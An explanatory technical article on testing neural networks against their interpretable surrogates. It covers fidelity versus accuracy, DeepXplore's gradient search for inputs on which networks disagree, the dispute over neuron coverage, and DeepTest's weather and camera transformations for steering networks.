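# Differential testing of neural networks and their interpretable surrogates under realistic input transformations

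## What a surrogate is and what it means to test it against its network

Differential testing finds faults in software by running two or more comparable programs on the same input and looking for differences in their outputs. Researchers later applied this and related methods to neural networks. DeepXplore, for example, searches for inputs on which similar networks give different outputs, while DeepTest checks a single driving network under changes in weather, light and camera position. Differential testing can also compare a network with its surrogate, a simpler model that people study to understand the network. A surrogate is useful only to the extent that it behaves like the network, and realistic changes to the inputs, such as tilting a photograph or rewording a sentence, can reveal differences that the original inputs do not.

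### Networks and their surrogates

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a non-linear function. The results become the inputs of the next layer. For a picture of a handwritten digit, the input is the brightness of every pixel and the output is a score for each of the ten digits. Training sets the parameters by repeatedly running the network on examples with known answers, measuring how far the outputs are from those answers, and adjusting each parameter slightly to reduce the error. Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, while training infers a network's rules from data (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2018, *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*).

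*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers specify how a model learns, not what it learns. Nobody wrote the network's rules, so there is nowhere to look them up. Anyone with a copy of the network can read all its parameters, but they don't explain why it classified a particular picture as a 7.

One response is to study something simpler in the network's place. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, gave two reasons for this in the mid-1990s. Designers and users need to see how a system reaches its decisions before they can be confident in it, and a readable model may reveal patterns in the data whose importance nobody had recognised. Training a readable model directly on the data would be easier, but on many problems the network predicts better. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in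 *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, add the aim that a person who understands the simple model should be able to predict what the original will do in unfamiliar situations, including where it will fail.

By convention, f is the original network and g is the surrogate. Surrogates differ considerably in how much of f they keep.

A decision tree or a linear model trained to imitate the network reproduces only its outputs. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions about the input, and a linear model computes a fixed weighted sum of the input's features. Craven and Shavlik's program, TREPAN, grows a tree by querying the network. Where training examples run short, it generates new ones and labels them with the network's outputs. It first expands the branch expected to increase the tree's agreement with the network the most. A limit on the number of questions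 keeps the tree small enough to read. In their experiments the limit was 15, and the finished trees averaged between 9 and 12 questions, depending on the task.

Other surrogates are edited copies of the network. Friedman and colleagues made such copies of small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer's attention steps determine how much information each position in a text receives from earlier positions by comparing two lists of numbers, a query and a key. The researchers either compressed the queries and keys to a few dimensions or replaced each one with the nearest of a limited set of typical values, then ran the result as a separate model.

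A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers think carries out a particular task. To run it alone, they overwrite the signals from all other components, for instance with values recorded on an input that lacks the relevant information, and check whether the network still performs the task. Barez and colleagues report that circuits typically account for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour they are meant to explain.

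A replacement model swaps some of the network's layers for sparse interpretable parts. One version uses cross-layer transcoders, which rebuild the output of the blocks that process each position separately, using a small number of active features that a person may be able to name. In an 18-layer language model, full replacement left the most likely next word unchanged on only about 50% of prompts, according to Barez and colleagues. Researchers can make the match exact on any single prompt by fixing the attention patterns at their original values and adding back the remaining error at each layer. Because these corrections guarantee the match, it is not evidence that the models agree on other prompts.

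### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is the degree to which the surrogate's behaviour matches the original network's, whether or not either is correct. Accuracy is the degree to which a model's outputs match the true answers. Craven and Shavlik measured both on the same test examples, defining a surrogate tree's accuracy as the percentage it classified correctly and its fidelity as the percentage to which it gave the same class as the network.

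| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene starts, the tree was right more often than it agreed with the network. The two models disagreed on 14.3% of examples, and because the task has two classes, exactly one of them was right each time. We can calculate that only the network was right on between 8 and 9% of all examples, and only the tree on between 5 and 6%. An accuracy score credits the tree for the smaller group, even though the tree misdescribes the network in both.

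A surrogate and its network can also have similar accuracies but disagree on many examples. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) scores the two separately. Its "performance degradation" is the relative gap between the accuracies of the surrogate and the original, and its surrogate fidelity is the share of predictions that match. On the promoter figures, the degradation is about 3%, while the models disagree on one example in seven.

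The two goals can also conflict. When the network gets an example wrong, changing the surrogate to match the network there raises its fidelity but lowers its accuracy, and changing it to match the truth does the reverse. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, named this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and argued that people should leave fidelity out of the evaluation when they use a network to get good predictive rules, and leave out accuracy when they extract rules to understand the network.

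A surrogate can be unfaithful by being better than the original. Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers to close nested brackets up to ten levels deep, then tested them on deeper nesting, where they got about 75% of closing brackets right. In one simplified version, each position took information only from the earlier position with the highest attention score. This version did slightly better than the original on the deeper brackets, so anyone who used it to predict the original's accuracy would have guessed too high.

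Fidelity in this sense concerns outputs. Two networks can produce the same output by different internal steps, as Barez and colleagues point out, so matching outputs do not show that the surrogate works the same way inside.

### The oracle problem

Every test needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether an output counts as a failure. For much software, a good oracle is hard to find. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large graph. It is easy to check that the path exists but hard to check that there is no shorter one.

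For a neural network that classifies digits, there is no complete specification of what makes a picture a 7, so the oracle is usually a person who labels examples by hand. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe this labeling as expensive, slow and prone to error. Testing the network on a hundred thousand new pictures may require someone to label every one.

Two classic ways around the problem appeared in reports from 1998. In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) described how the computer maker DIGITAL tested compilers for the programming language C, the programs that translate C code into a form a machine can run. A generator wrote random C programs, several compilers translated each one, and the test system compared the results. If one compiler's result differed from the others, it indicated a possible bug, and nobody had to work out beforehand what the program should print.

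Most of the ingenuity went into generating useful inputs. Random characters seldom tested anything beyond a compiler's first stage, so the team defined seven levels of input quality, from strings of characters up to valid programs that resembled real code. The system then shortened the failing programs, typically from 500 or 600 lines to a few, by deleting pieces and checking that the failure remained. The method exposed new bugs every day, most of them in the compilers DIGITAL had brought in for comparison.

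Two compilers can differ and both be correct, though, because the C standard leaves some behaviour open. A difference between two programs also doesn't show which one is at fault. To rank competing compilers, McKeeman suggested going with the majority and leaving the makers of an outvoted compiler to fix it or prove the majority wrong. If every compiler shares a bug, their outputs agree and the test misses it.

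Metamorphic testing needs only one program. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed it as a way to reuse tests that a program has already passed. The tester changes the input of such a test in a way that has a predictable effect on the correct output, then runs the program again. The rule that connects the two outputs is called a metamorphic relation.

The sine function makes a simple example, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, use to introduce the idea. Few people know the sine of 1.3 offhand. But for every x,

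sin(−x) = −sin(x) and sin(x + 2π) = sin(x).

Because sin(−x) = −sin(x), a sine program that returns 0.9636 for 1.3 and anything other than −0.9636 for −1.3 contains an error, and a tester can detect it without looking up the correct values.

Chen and colleagues describe a more striking case, a faulty program for solving systems of linear equations. The program solved one system of three equations correctly, but when two of the equations were swapped, it reported that no solution existed, even though the order of the equations cannot affect the solution. A tester who only substituted the first answer back into the equations would have found nothing wrong.

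Passing a relation proves much less than failing one. For example, a program that returns 0 for every input satisfies both sine relations above. Relations for neural networks are also looser than those of mathematics, because they depend on a judgement about the world. Zhang and colleagues assume that a driving network should choose about the same steering angle for a road in rain as in sunshine, and they allow a margin because a small change of angle may be safe.

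### Four outputs and what they can show

Testing a surrogate on altered inputs borrows the alteration from metamorphic testing and the comparison from differential testing. Let x be a seed input, an unmodified example such as a scan of a handwritten digit. Let T be a semantic transformation: a change that corresponds to something in the world or in language, such as rotation, dimmer light or a paraphrase. A parameter θ sets its strength, for example the number of degrees of rotation. Running both models on both inputs yields four outputs, f(x), f(T(x)), g(x) and g(T(x)), which allow these comparisons:

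| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| f(x) with f(T(x)) | Robustness of the original network |
| g(x) with g(T(x)) | Robustness of the surrogate |
| f(x) with g(x) | Fidelity on the seed input |
| f(T(x)) with g(T(x)) | Fidelity on the transformed input |

Here is an invented example. The seed is an upright handwritten 7, and T rotates it by 15 degrees. The network outputs 7 for the upright digit and 1 for the rotated one. The surrogate outputs 7 both times.

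The surrogate is robust to this rotation, but the network is not. They agree on the upright digit, so a fidelity test using only seed inputs would not detect the problem. The rotated digit is a disagreement input because their outputs differ on it. A 7 tilted by 15 degrees is still a 7, so the surrogate is correct but unfaithful to the network. A researcher who studied only the surrogate would conclude that the network classifies tilted digits correctly, and would miss the kind of weakness that studying a surrogate should reveal.

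Suppose instead that the surrogate also outputs 1 for the rotated digit. Both models are then wrong and neither is robust, but the surrogate is faithful on both inputs. Because it reproduces the network's mistake, a researcher can use it to look for the cause.

In a fidelity test, the original network is the oracle. Fidelity is usually scored this way already. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) replaces the label of each test example with the black box's output, f(x), before scoring the surrogate, and *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) also defines fidelity with the black box's output as the oracle. No one has to label the rotated digit, and each comparison takes one run of each model, so a tester can try as many altered inputs as computing time allows.

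The test also does not need a third model to break the tie. A majority vote would do harm, because two more models that output 7 would outvote the network, and the surrogate would pass despite disagreeing with the network. McKeeman's paper describes a close parallel in which a company retires an old compiler. Customers may depend on the old behaviour, so a differential test flags every result where the new compiler differs from the old one, whether or not the new result is correct.

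Using the network as the oracle also gives the tester more freedom in choosing T. Metamorphic testing requires a change whose effect on the right answer is predictable, but a fidelity test doesn't. For example, turning a 6 upside down makes it look like a 9, so the label can't be expected to stay the same, but a faithful surrogate should still give the same output as the network. T does have to produce a valid input, one that could plausibly occur in the domain the test is meant to represent. If f and g disagree only on pictures that nobody would feed to the network, the surrogate may still be a good guide to the cases its users care about.

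## DeepXplore: searching for inputs on which similar networks disagree

Comparing two models takes little effort, but a tester still has to find inputs on which they differ. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) turns that search into an optimisation problem. Its program takes several networks trained for the same task, starts from an input on which they all agree, and changes it in small steps until one network's output differs from the rest. The program needs no labelled examples, but it needs every parameter of every network to calculate each change.

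### The search

DeepXplore has two aims: to make the networks disagree, and to activate as many of their neurons as possible. A neuron is one of the simple units that make up a network's layers, and it is active on an input if its output exceeds a threshold t. The neuron coverage of a set X of test inputs is the share of neurons that are active for at least one of them:

coverage(X) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ X}| / |N|

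Here N is the set of all neurons, out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x, and vertical bars denote the number of members in a set. In an example from the paper, a picture of a red car activates five of eight neurons, so its coverage is 62.5%. If a second picture activated two of the other three, the pair would cover 87.5%.

The formula printed in 2017 has "for all x" where this one has "for at least one x". Read literally, it would count only the neurons that are active on every input, so adding a test could never raise coverage. This must be a mistake, because the paper uses "at least one" when describing its experiments. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) print the corrected version in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*.

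The search itself runs as follows.

1. Take a seed input x and note the class c that all the networks assign to it.
2. Choose one network, F_j, at random. The program will try to change this network's output while keeping the others' the same.
3. Choose a neuron n that no test has activated so far.
4. Calculate the gradient of the joint objective below with respect to the input.
5. Edit the gradient so that the change is realistic, multiply it by a step size s, and add the result to the input.
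6. Run all the networks on the new input. If F_j now gives a different class from the others, save the input, record which neurons it activated, and move on to the next seed. Otherwise go back to step 3.

The program cycles through the seeds until it reaches a coverage target set by the tester. The joint objective is

objective(x) = Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ1 · F_j(x)[c] + λ2 · f_n(x)

where F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c, its "confidence" in that class, and f_n(x) is the output of the inactive neuron. The first term rewards the other networks for keeping their original output. The second penalises the chosen network for keeping its own, and the third rewards the input for bringing a new neuron closer to its threshold.

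For a picture, the gradient is a list with one number for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the objective changes as that value increases. Moving the input a small enough step in the direction of the gradient therefore raises the objective. DeepXplore uses gradients to adjust the input while holding the weights fixed, whereas training uses them to adjust the weights.

Suppose three networks sort pictures into cars and faces, with λ1 = 1 and λ2 = 0.1 (the numbers are invented). On the seed, the chosen network's confidence in "car" is 0.92, the other two have 0.95 and 0.90, and the inactive neuron outputs 0. The objective is 0.95 + 0.90 − 0.92 = 0.93. After several steps, the chosen network's confidence has fallen to 0.30 and the others' to 0.85 and 0.80, and the neuron outputs 0.5. The objective is now 0.85 + 0.80 − 0.30 + 0.05 = 1.40. The chosen network now classifies the picture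 as a face while the other two still classify it as a car, so the program saves it.

A larger λ1 puts more weight on changing the chosen network's output and less on holding the others steady. A larger λ2 puts more weight on activating new neurons and less on finding disagreements. Raising t makes neurons harder to activate. A small step size s slows the search, while a large one can make it jump back and forth across the best point. On photographs, the program took 9.3 seconds on average to find its first disagreement input with s = 0.01, about 1.1 seconds with s = 10, and 6.7 seconds with s = 100.

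A gradient describes a network's behavior only near the current input, so the search can miss a disagreement that lies in another direction. A later, shorter version of *DeepXplore* in *Communications of the ACM* states that the method cannot guarantee that a network has no errors. The method also slows down, and sometimes fails, when the networks are nearly identical.

### Editing the gradient to keep inputs realistic

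Following the unedited gradient changes each pixel by a different amount, which looks like noise. Pei and colleagues found most realism requirements hard to write into the objective, so they used simple rules to alter the gradient at every step. The seed input already meets the requirements, and each altered step keeps them satisfied.

- For lighting, the program adds the same amount to all pixels or subtracts it from all of them. The average of the gradient determines whether the picture gets brighter or darker.
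- For an object blocking part of the lens, it keeps the gradient inside one small rectangle and discards the rest. The rectangle can be anywhere in the picture.
- For dirt on the lens, it picks many tiny square patches and allows them only to get darker. If the average gradient in a patch is positive, the program sets that patch's gradient to zero.
- For Android apps, the input is a list of features that an app either has or lacks. The program may only add features, and only in the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. The app's code stays the same, and it loses no permission that it needs to run.

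For PDF files, the program follows restrictions on each feature that earlier researchers had worked out.

The lighting rule lets the search change only the picture's overall brightness, however many pixels it has. The gradient only determines whether to brighten or darken the picture, so a tester could cover the same range by trying a series of brightness levels.

These rules also limit the kind of change without ensuring that the result is a valid input. The lighting rule, for example, allows a picture to become completely white. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran the published code of DeepXplore and the driving tool DeepTest and found that both had turned many road scenes into plain white images. These images kept their original steering labels even though they no longer showed the road.

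### Results from 2017

Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets, with 2,000 randomly selected seeds per run. The table gives the number of disagreement inputs for each network, in the order listed.

| Task | Networks | Disagreement inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| Photographs of objects | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
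| Steering a car | Three variants of Nvidia's DAVE-2 | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
| Detecting malicious PDFs | Two, three and four hidden layers | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | Three small networks | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 |

The program ran on a laptop and took less than a second, on average, to generate each input. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left along a bend, but steered to the right, into the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker. In another, the program added three entries to a malicious app's manifest, including permission to make phone calls, and a detector then classified the app as harmless.

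These results come from networks of the time, which had between 52 and about 94,000 neurons. Gradient search could quickly find inputs on which similar networks disagreed, even when all of them were accurate on ordinary test data. The three digit-recognition networks, for instance, each scored above 98%. The results do not measure how often such networks disagree in use, because the program was searching for disagreements.

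The paper also compared neuron coverage across test sets of equal size. DeepXplore's inputs covered 34.4% more neurons on average than randomly selected inputs, and 33.2% more than adversarial inputs, which contain tiny calculated changes meant to fool a network. Only DeepXplore tried to raise coverage, so the comparison confirms that its optimisation worked, but doesn't show whether the extra coverage made the tests better.

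Pei and colleagues ran the digit experiment with the coverage term (λ2 = 1) and without it (λ2 = 0). They measured diversity by adding up the pixel changes between each generated image and its seed, then averaging the totals across images.

| Run | Diversity without / with | Coverage without / with | Disagreement inputs without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237.9 / 283.3 | 69.4% / 70.6% | 871 / 776 |
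| 2 | 194.6 / 253.2 | 66.7% / 67.8% | 789 / 680 |
| 3 | 170.8 / 182.7 | 68.9% / 70.2% | 734 / 658 |

The coverage term increased the distance from the seed by 7% to 30% and reduced the number of disagreement inputs by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues considered this a good trade, because many disagreements may have the same cause. But distance from the seed is a poor measure of diversity. This experiment used only the lighting rule, so a greater distance means that the program made the digits much brighter or darker, not that it found more kinds of failure.

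### The limits of majority voting

When their networks disagreed, Pei and colleagues took the majority's output as correct, as McKeeman had suggested for compilers, and used it to label new training data automatically. They added 100 disagreement inputs to the digit networks' training set and trained the networks for five more rounds. Average accuracy improved by 1–3% more than it did with 100 random or adversarial inputs, so the majority labels were at least good enough to help.

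Differential testing has the same weaknesses with networks as with compilers. It misses mistakes that all the networks share, and a network that disagrees with the others may be the correct one. Suppose that three networks for a two-class task are each wrong on 10% of inputs. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 27% of inputs, and the network that differs from the other two is right in a tenth of those cases. If their errors always coincide, the networks never disagree, so the test finds none of the errors.

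Pei and colleagues thought networks were unlikely to share mistakes, because developers usually build and train them independently. But their own test networks were not very independent. The three digit networks learned from the same 60,000 images, and the three driving networks learned from the same recordings. If a kind of road is missing from those recordings, all three driving networks may handle it badly in the same way.

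The search can also produce inputs on which the majority of networks is wrong. Its objective favors inputs that the other networks still assign to the seed's class, whether or not the altered image still belongs to that class. For example, if a change inside a rectangle erases the top bar of a 7, the remaining stroke looks like a 1. If two networks still output 7 and one outputs 1, the majority label is 7, though a person might well say 1.

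Another obstacle, as Harel-Canada and colleagues point out, is that differential testing needs several networks for the same task, which becomes less practical as training gets more expensive.

### The dispute over neuron coverage

Neuron coverage appears to offer a way to decide both which inputs to try on a surrogate and when to stop testing. It is modelled on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. Code coverage is of little use for testing a neural network, because almost any input runs all the code. In Pei and colleagues' experiments, ten random inputs ran every line of code for all fifteen networks but never activated more than 34% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75.

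The argument for neuron coverage is that each neuron tends to detect its own feature of the input, so a neuron that has never been active represents an untested rule. As evidence, Pei and colleagues compared pairs of digit images in LeNet-5, where a typical image activated about 84 of the 268 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, and two images of different digits shared 45.9. Neuron activity therefore depends on what the image shows, but this does not establish that a test set with higher coverage finds more faults.

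Harel-Canada and colleagues questioned the premise and also tested the conclusion. They note that many neurons respond to a mixture of things, such as cats, foxes and cars. Even if one neuron detected only vehicles and another only stop signs, a single picture containing both would cover both neurons, and the network would remain untested on pictures with only one of them.

They took two standard methods for generating adversarial inputs and added a term that spreads activity more evenly across a layer's neurons, which tends to raise coverage. They varied the term's weight and generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each, for eight networks. Then they calculated how coverage correlated with three qualities of a test set: how many faults it exposed, how natural its images looked, and how evenly the network's outputs were spread over the classes. This gave 64 results for each quality, from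 different networks, attacks and coverage thresholds.

Very few of these showed the strong positive correlation (0.7 or more) that a good guide should have: two for faults, one for naturalness and three for evenness. For faults, 33 of the 64 correlations were negative. An experiment with digits shows how coverage can mislead. Images of 8 activate more neurons than images of other digits, so the easiest way to raise coverage is to make every image look more like an 8. Harel-Canada and colleagues started with equal numbers of each digit and raised coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the images as 8s.

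They concluded that raising coverage makes tests worse. Their figures better support the weaker claim that coverage is a poor predictor of how many faults a test set will find, since 58% of the correlations between coverage and faults were weak, whether positive or negative. The success rate of the attacks did fall from 65% to 35% as the weight on coverage increased, but adding any second objective may well make a search worse at its first. They also counted only successful adversarial attacks as faults, and they say explicitly that neuron coverage is not useless.

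Other researchers had similar doubts. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that earlier tools found faults because they searched for adversarial inputs, and that high coverage contributed little. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues found that a gradient-based attack exposed more faults than a coverage-guided tool. Yang and colleagues repeated that study with nine networks on four datasets and confirmed the result.

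To test more directly whether coverage is a useful guide, Yang and colleagues divided the generated images into those that had raised coverage and those that had not, and retrained networks on each group. If coverage identifies valuable tests, the first group should produce better networks, but they found no significant difference. The coverage-guided tools did, however, expose failures that gradient-based attacks missed, since retraining on those attacks did not repair the faults the tools had found. This result held even when the researchers allowed only small pixel changes, without the rotation and blurring that the tools also use.

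Despite the criticism, *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) still described the link between higher coverage and more detected errors as confirmed by later studies. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) defend coverage more carefully in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. They argue that coverage and the ability to find faults differ, since a test set of only unusual cases may expose many faults while leaving ordinary behaviour untested. They object that most studies count only adversarial inputs as faults, whereas developers also worry about coding mistakes and badly chosen training settings.

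Their paper mainly criticizes Neural Coverage, a 2023 measure that uses the spread of neurons' outputs and the way they vary together instead of a threshold. Its value can fall when a tester adds tests. If a neuron outputs +10 and −10 on two tests, the variance is 100, and two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. Its designers addressed this by ignoring tests that lower the score, but that makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images, the scores differed by up to 10.4%. Ordinary neuron coverage never falls when tests are added, doesn't depend on their order, and cannot exceed 100%.

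This is a reasonable defence of coverage as a record of what a test set has exercised. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool for that purpose, which reports neuron coverage and several variants. DeepXplore, however, uses coverage to decide how to change an input, and the evidence is against that use. A low score can still be a useful sign that the inputs are too similar, but reaching a high one is not a reason to stop testing.

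### Alternatives to neuron coverage

Some later methods also measure coverage but count something else. *DeepGauge* (2018) divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts how many the tests reach. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) focuses on the components that matter most to the network's output. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes surprise coverage, which measures how much the neurons' outputs on a test differ from those on the training data. It divides this scale of difference into equal intervals and counts how many the tests reach. The survey also lists a coverage measure designed for transformers.

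Others abandon coverage. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) argues that testing should be statistical and reflect the conditions in which people will use the network. In *RobOT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) search near a seed for inputs where the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, is as high as possible. Their program judges whether it has found one by the size of the gradient, which approaches zero as the loss levels off at a peak. It then retrains the network on these inputs and repeats the process until the network is robust enough or the testing budget runs out. Wang and colleagues report that RobOT improved robustness 50.65% more than DeepGini, an earlier method for selecting tests.

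Calculating this loss requires the correct label. RobOT uses the seed's label for every altered version, so it works only with changes that keep the correct label the same, unlike a differential test.

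## DeepTest: checking one network across weather, lighting and camera changes

DeepTest (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tests neural networks that steer cars from camera images. It needs only one network, whereas DeepXplore needs several that do the same job, because it relies on the metamorphic relation that a little fog or a slightly tilted camera should hardly change the steering angle.

Tian and colleagues tried DeepTest on three networks from a public competition held by Udacity, an online education company. Rambo, which came second, takes the differences between three successive images as its input. Chauffeur, which came third, combines features from the previous 100 images, and Epoch, which came sixth, uses one image at a time. Each network outputs a steering angle of up to 25 degrees to either side, which the researchers divided by 25 to get a number between −1 and 1.

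### Nine changes to a road scene

DeepTest uses nine semantic transformations in three groups. Linear transformations change the value of each pixel separately, affine ones move pixels but keep straight lines straight, and convolutional ones mix each pixel with its neighbours.

| Group | Transformation | What it does | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Brightness | Adds β to every pixel value | β from 10 to 100, in steps of 10 |
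| Linear | Contrast | Multiplies every pixel value by α | α from 1.2 to 3.0, in steps of 0.2 |
| Affine | Translation | Shifts the image along both axes | (10, 10) to (100, 100), in steps of 10 |
| Affine | Scaling | Enlarges the image | 1.5 to 6 times, in steps of 0.5 |
| Affine | Horizontal shearing | Slants the image sideways | −1.0 to −0.1, in steps of 0.1 |
| Affine | Rotation | Turns the image by an angle q | 3 to 30 degrees, in steps of 3 |
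| Convolutional | Blurring | Smooths out detail | Four kinds of filter, most in several sizes |
| Convolutional | Fog | Applies several Photoshop filters | No graded strength |
| Convolutional | Rain | Applies several Photoshop filters | No graded strength |

For a pixel with value p, the new values under brightness and contrast are

p′ = p + β and p′ = αp.

Multiplication spreads the values out. With α = 1.2, pixels of 50 and 100 become 60 and 120, so the gap between them grows from 50 to 60.

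Each affine transformation gives every point (x, y) a new position. For a rotation by q, this is

x′ = x cos q − y sin q
y′ = x sin q + y cos q.

A point 100 pixels to the right of the centre of rotation moves vertically by about 5 pixels when the image is rotated by 3 degrees, and by 50 pixels when it is rotated by 30 degrees. The simplest blurring filter replaces each pixel with the average of the pixels in a small square around it.

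DeepTest's brightness settings all make the image lighter, so its tests would miss failures that appear only in darker images, like DeepXplore's guardrail case. Its sixfold enlargement also goes far beyond what a knock to the camera would cause.

### Combining the changes

There are too many combinations of transformations and strengths to try them all, so DeepTest uses a greedy search guided by neuron coverage, the measure introduced with DeepXplore. It applies two randomly chosen transformations at random strengths to an image and runs the network on the result. If coverage rises, it saves the new image, prioritizes those two transformations in its next attempts, and later uses the new image as a starting point for further changes. After a set number of failed attempts, it moves on to another image.

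Starting from 100 seeds, the search produced 254 images for Chauffeur's image-processing part, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo. Chauffeur's 254 images activated 88% of the neurons, compared with 75% for 7,000 images that each had a single transformation.

DeepTest feeds altered images back into its search, so the changes accumulate. *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* (2021) shows a picture that DeepTest badly distorted through repeated affine changes. In the same study, the number of faults DeepTest found in one image classifier fell from 1,020 to 697 when the researchers removed images with pixel values outside the permitted range of 0 to 255. Adding a constant to a bright pixel can push its value above 255.

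### What counts as a failure

Requiring exactly the same angle before and after the change would produce many false alarms. Tian and colleagues therefore allow an error that depends on how well the network does on unmodified images. If y_i is the human steering label for seed x_i, the output on the transformed image must satisfy

(y_i − f(T(x_i)))² ≤ λ · MSE_orig

where

MSE_orig = (1/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i))²

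is the network's mean squared error on the n original images. The tester chooses λ. A larger value gives fewer false alarms but misses more real failures.

Chauffeur's mean squared error was 0.06. With λ = 5, the limit on squared error is 0.30, so the output may differ from the human angle by √0.30, or about 0.55. If the reported errors are on the scale from −1 to 1, that is about 14 degrees. The same λ allows Rambo, with an error of 0.05, to be 12.5 degrees off, and Epoch, with 0.10, almost 18. The allowed deviation on altered images is therefore larger for a network that steers worse on ordinary ones.

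The rule also requires a human steering angle for every seed image, though the altered images inherit their seed's label. Because the rule compares the network with a person, it does not directly test whether the network is consistent. Suppose the human angle is 0 and Chauffeur outputs 0.6 both before and after the change. The squared error is 0.36, so DeepTest reports a failure even though the change had no effect. If Chauffeur instead outputs 0.3 before and −0.3 after, the squared error is only 0.09 and the image passes, although the steering has swung by 15 degrees.

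Inheriting the label makes sense only if the correct angle stays the same, and a large rotation may change it. Tian and colleagues point out that after a turn of 30 degrees, it is hard to define the correct output automatically without knowing what the image shows. To exclude such cases, they added a second filter. For each transformation at each strength, they calculated the mean squared error over all the altered images and kept that setting only if

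|MSE_(T,θ) − MSE_orig| ≤ ε.

The filter removes settings at which the correct angle has probably changed for many images, but it also removes settings at which the correct angle has not changed and the network fails badly on many images. If a network steered wildly in every brightened picture, its average error would jump and the filter would discard those failures. For Chauffeur at ε = 0.03, the average error at any setting that passes is at most 0.09, so no more than 30% of the images at that setting can have errors above the failure limit of 0.30.

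A fidelity test uses the original network as its oracle, so it needs neither the labels nor this filter. The tester could therefore keep any large rotations that give valid inputs.

### What DeepTest reported

With λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, DeepTest reported 6,339 failures. A sentence in the paper swaps the totals for fog and rain, but its tables agree on these figures:

| Source of the images | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
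|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple transformations | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |
| Total | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 |

The simple transformations are the seven other than fog and rain, each applied on its own. Rambo's failures in fog made up 65% of all failures, but in rain it failed less often than either of the other networks. Epoch had the fewest failures overall, but also the loosest limit.

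The rows are not directly comparable, because Tian and colleagues applied the ε filter only to the simple transformations. They reasoned that fog and rain should not change the correct angle, and that they could not filter out a single transformation when the search had combined several. If the 820 guided failures come from the 1,339 images described above, about 61% of those images failed. Such a high rate may be due as much to how distorted the images were as to the networks.

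The researchers also checked the reports by eye and agreed that 130 were false positives, where the network's output was safe. These made up 2% of all reports, but 8% of those from simple transformations and 6% of those from guided search. The researchers describe this check as subjective and approximate.

DeepTest retrained Epoch on its original data plus about two thirds of a set of synthetic foggy and rainy images, then tested it on the rest. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. On the original images, the error fell slightly, from 0.10 to 0.09. However, the same Photoshop filters produced both the training and test images, so the improvement may not carry over to real fog and rain.

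### How the tolerance changes the count

The number of failures depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Simple transformations (ε = 0.03) | Fog | Rain | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 2 | 6,778 | 6,503 | 2,650 | 1,026 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

As λ rises from 1 to 10, the number of failures for simple transformations falls from 23,391 to 3, while the number for fog falls by only about two thirds. Simple transformations produce the most failures at λ = 1 but the fewest at λ = 5. Raising the second threshold, ε, from 0.01 to 0.05 at λ = 5 increases the number of failures for simple transformations from 95 to 641.

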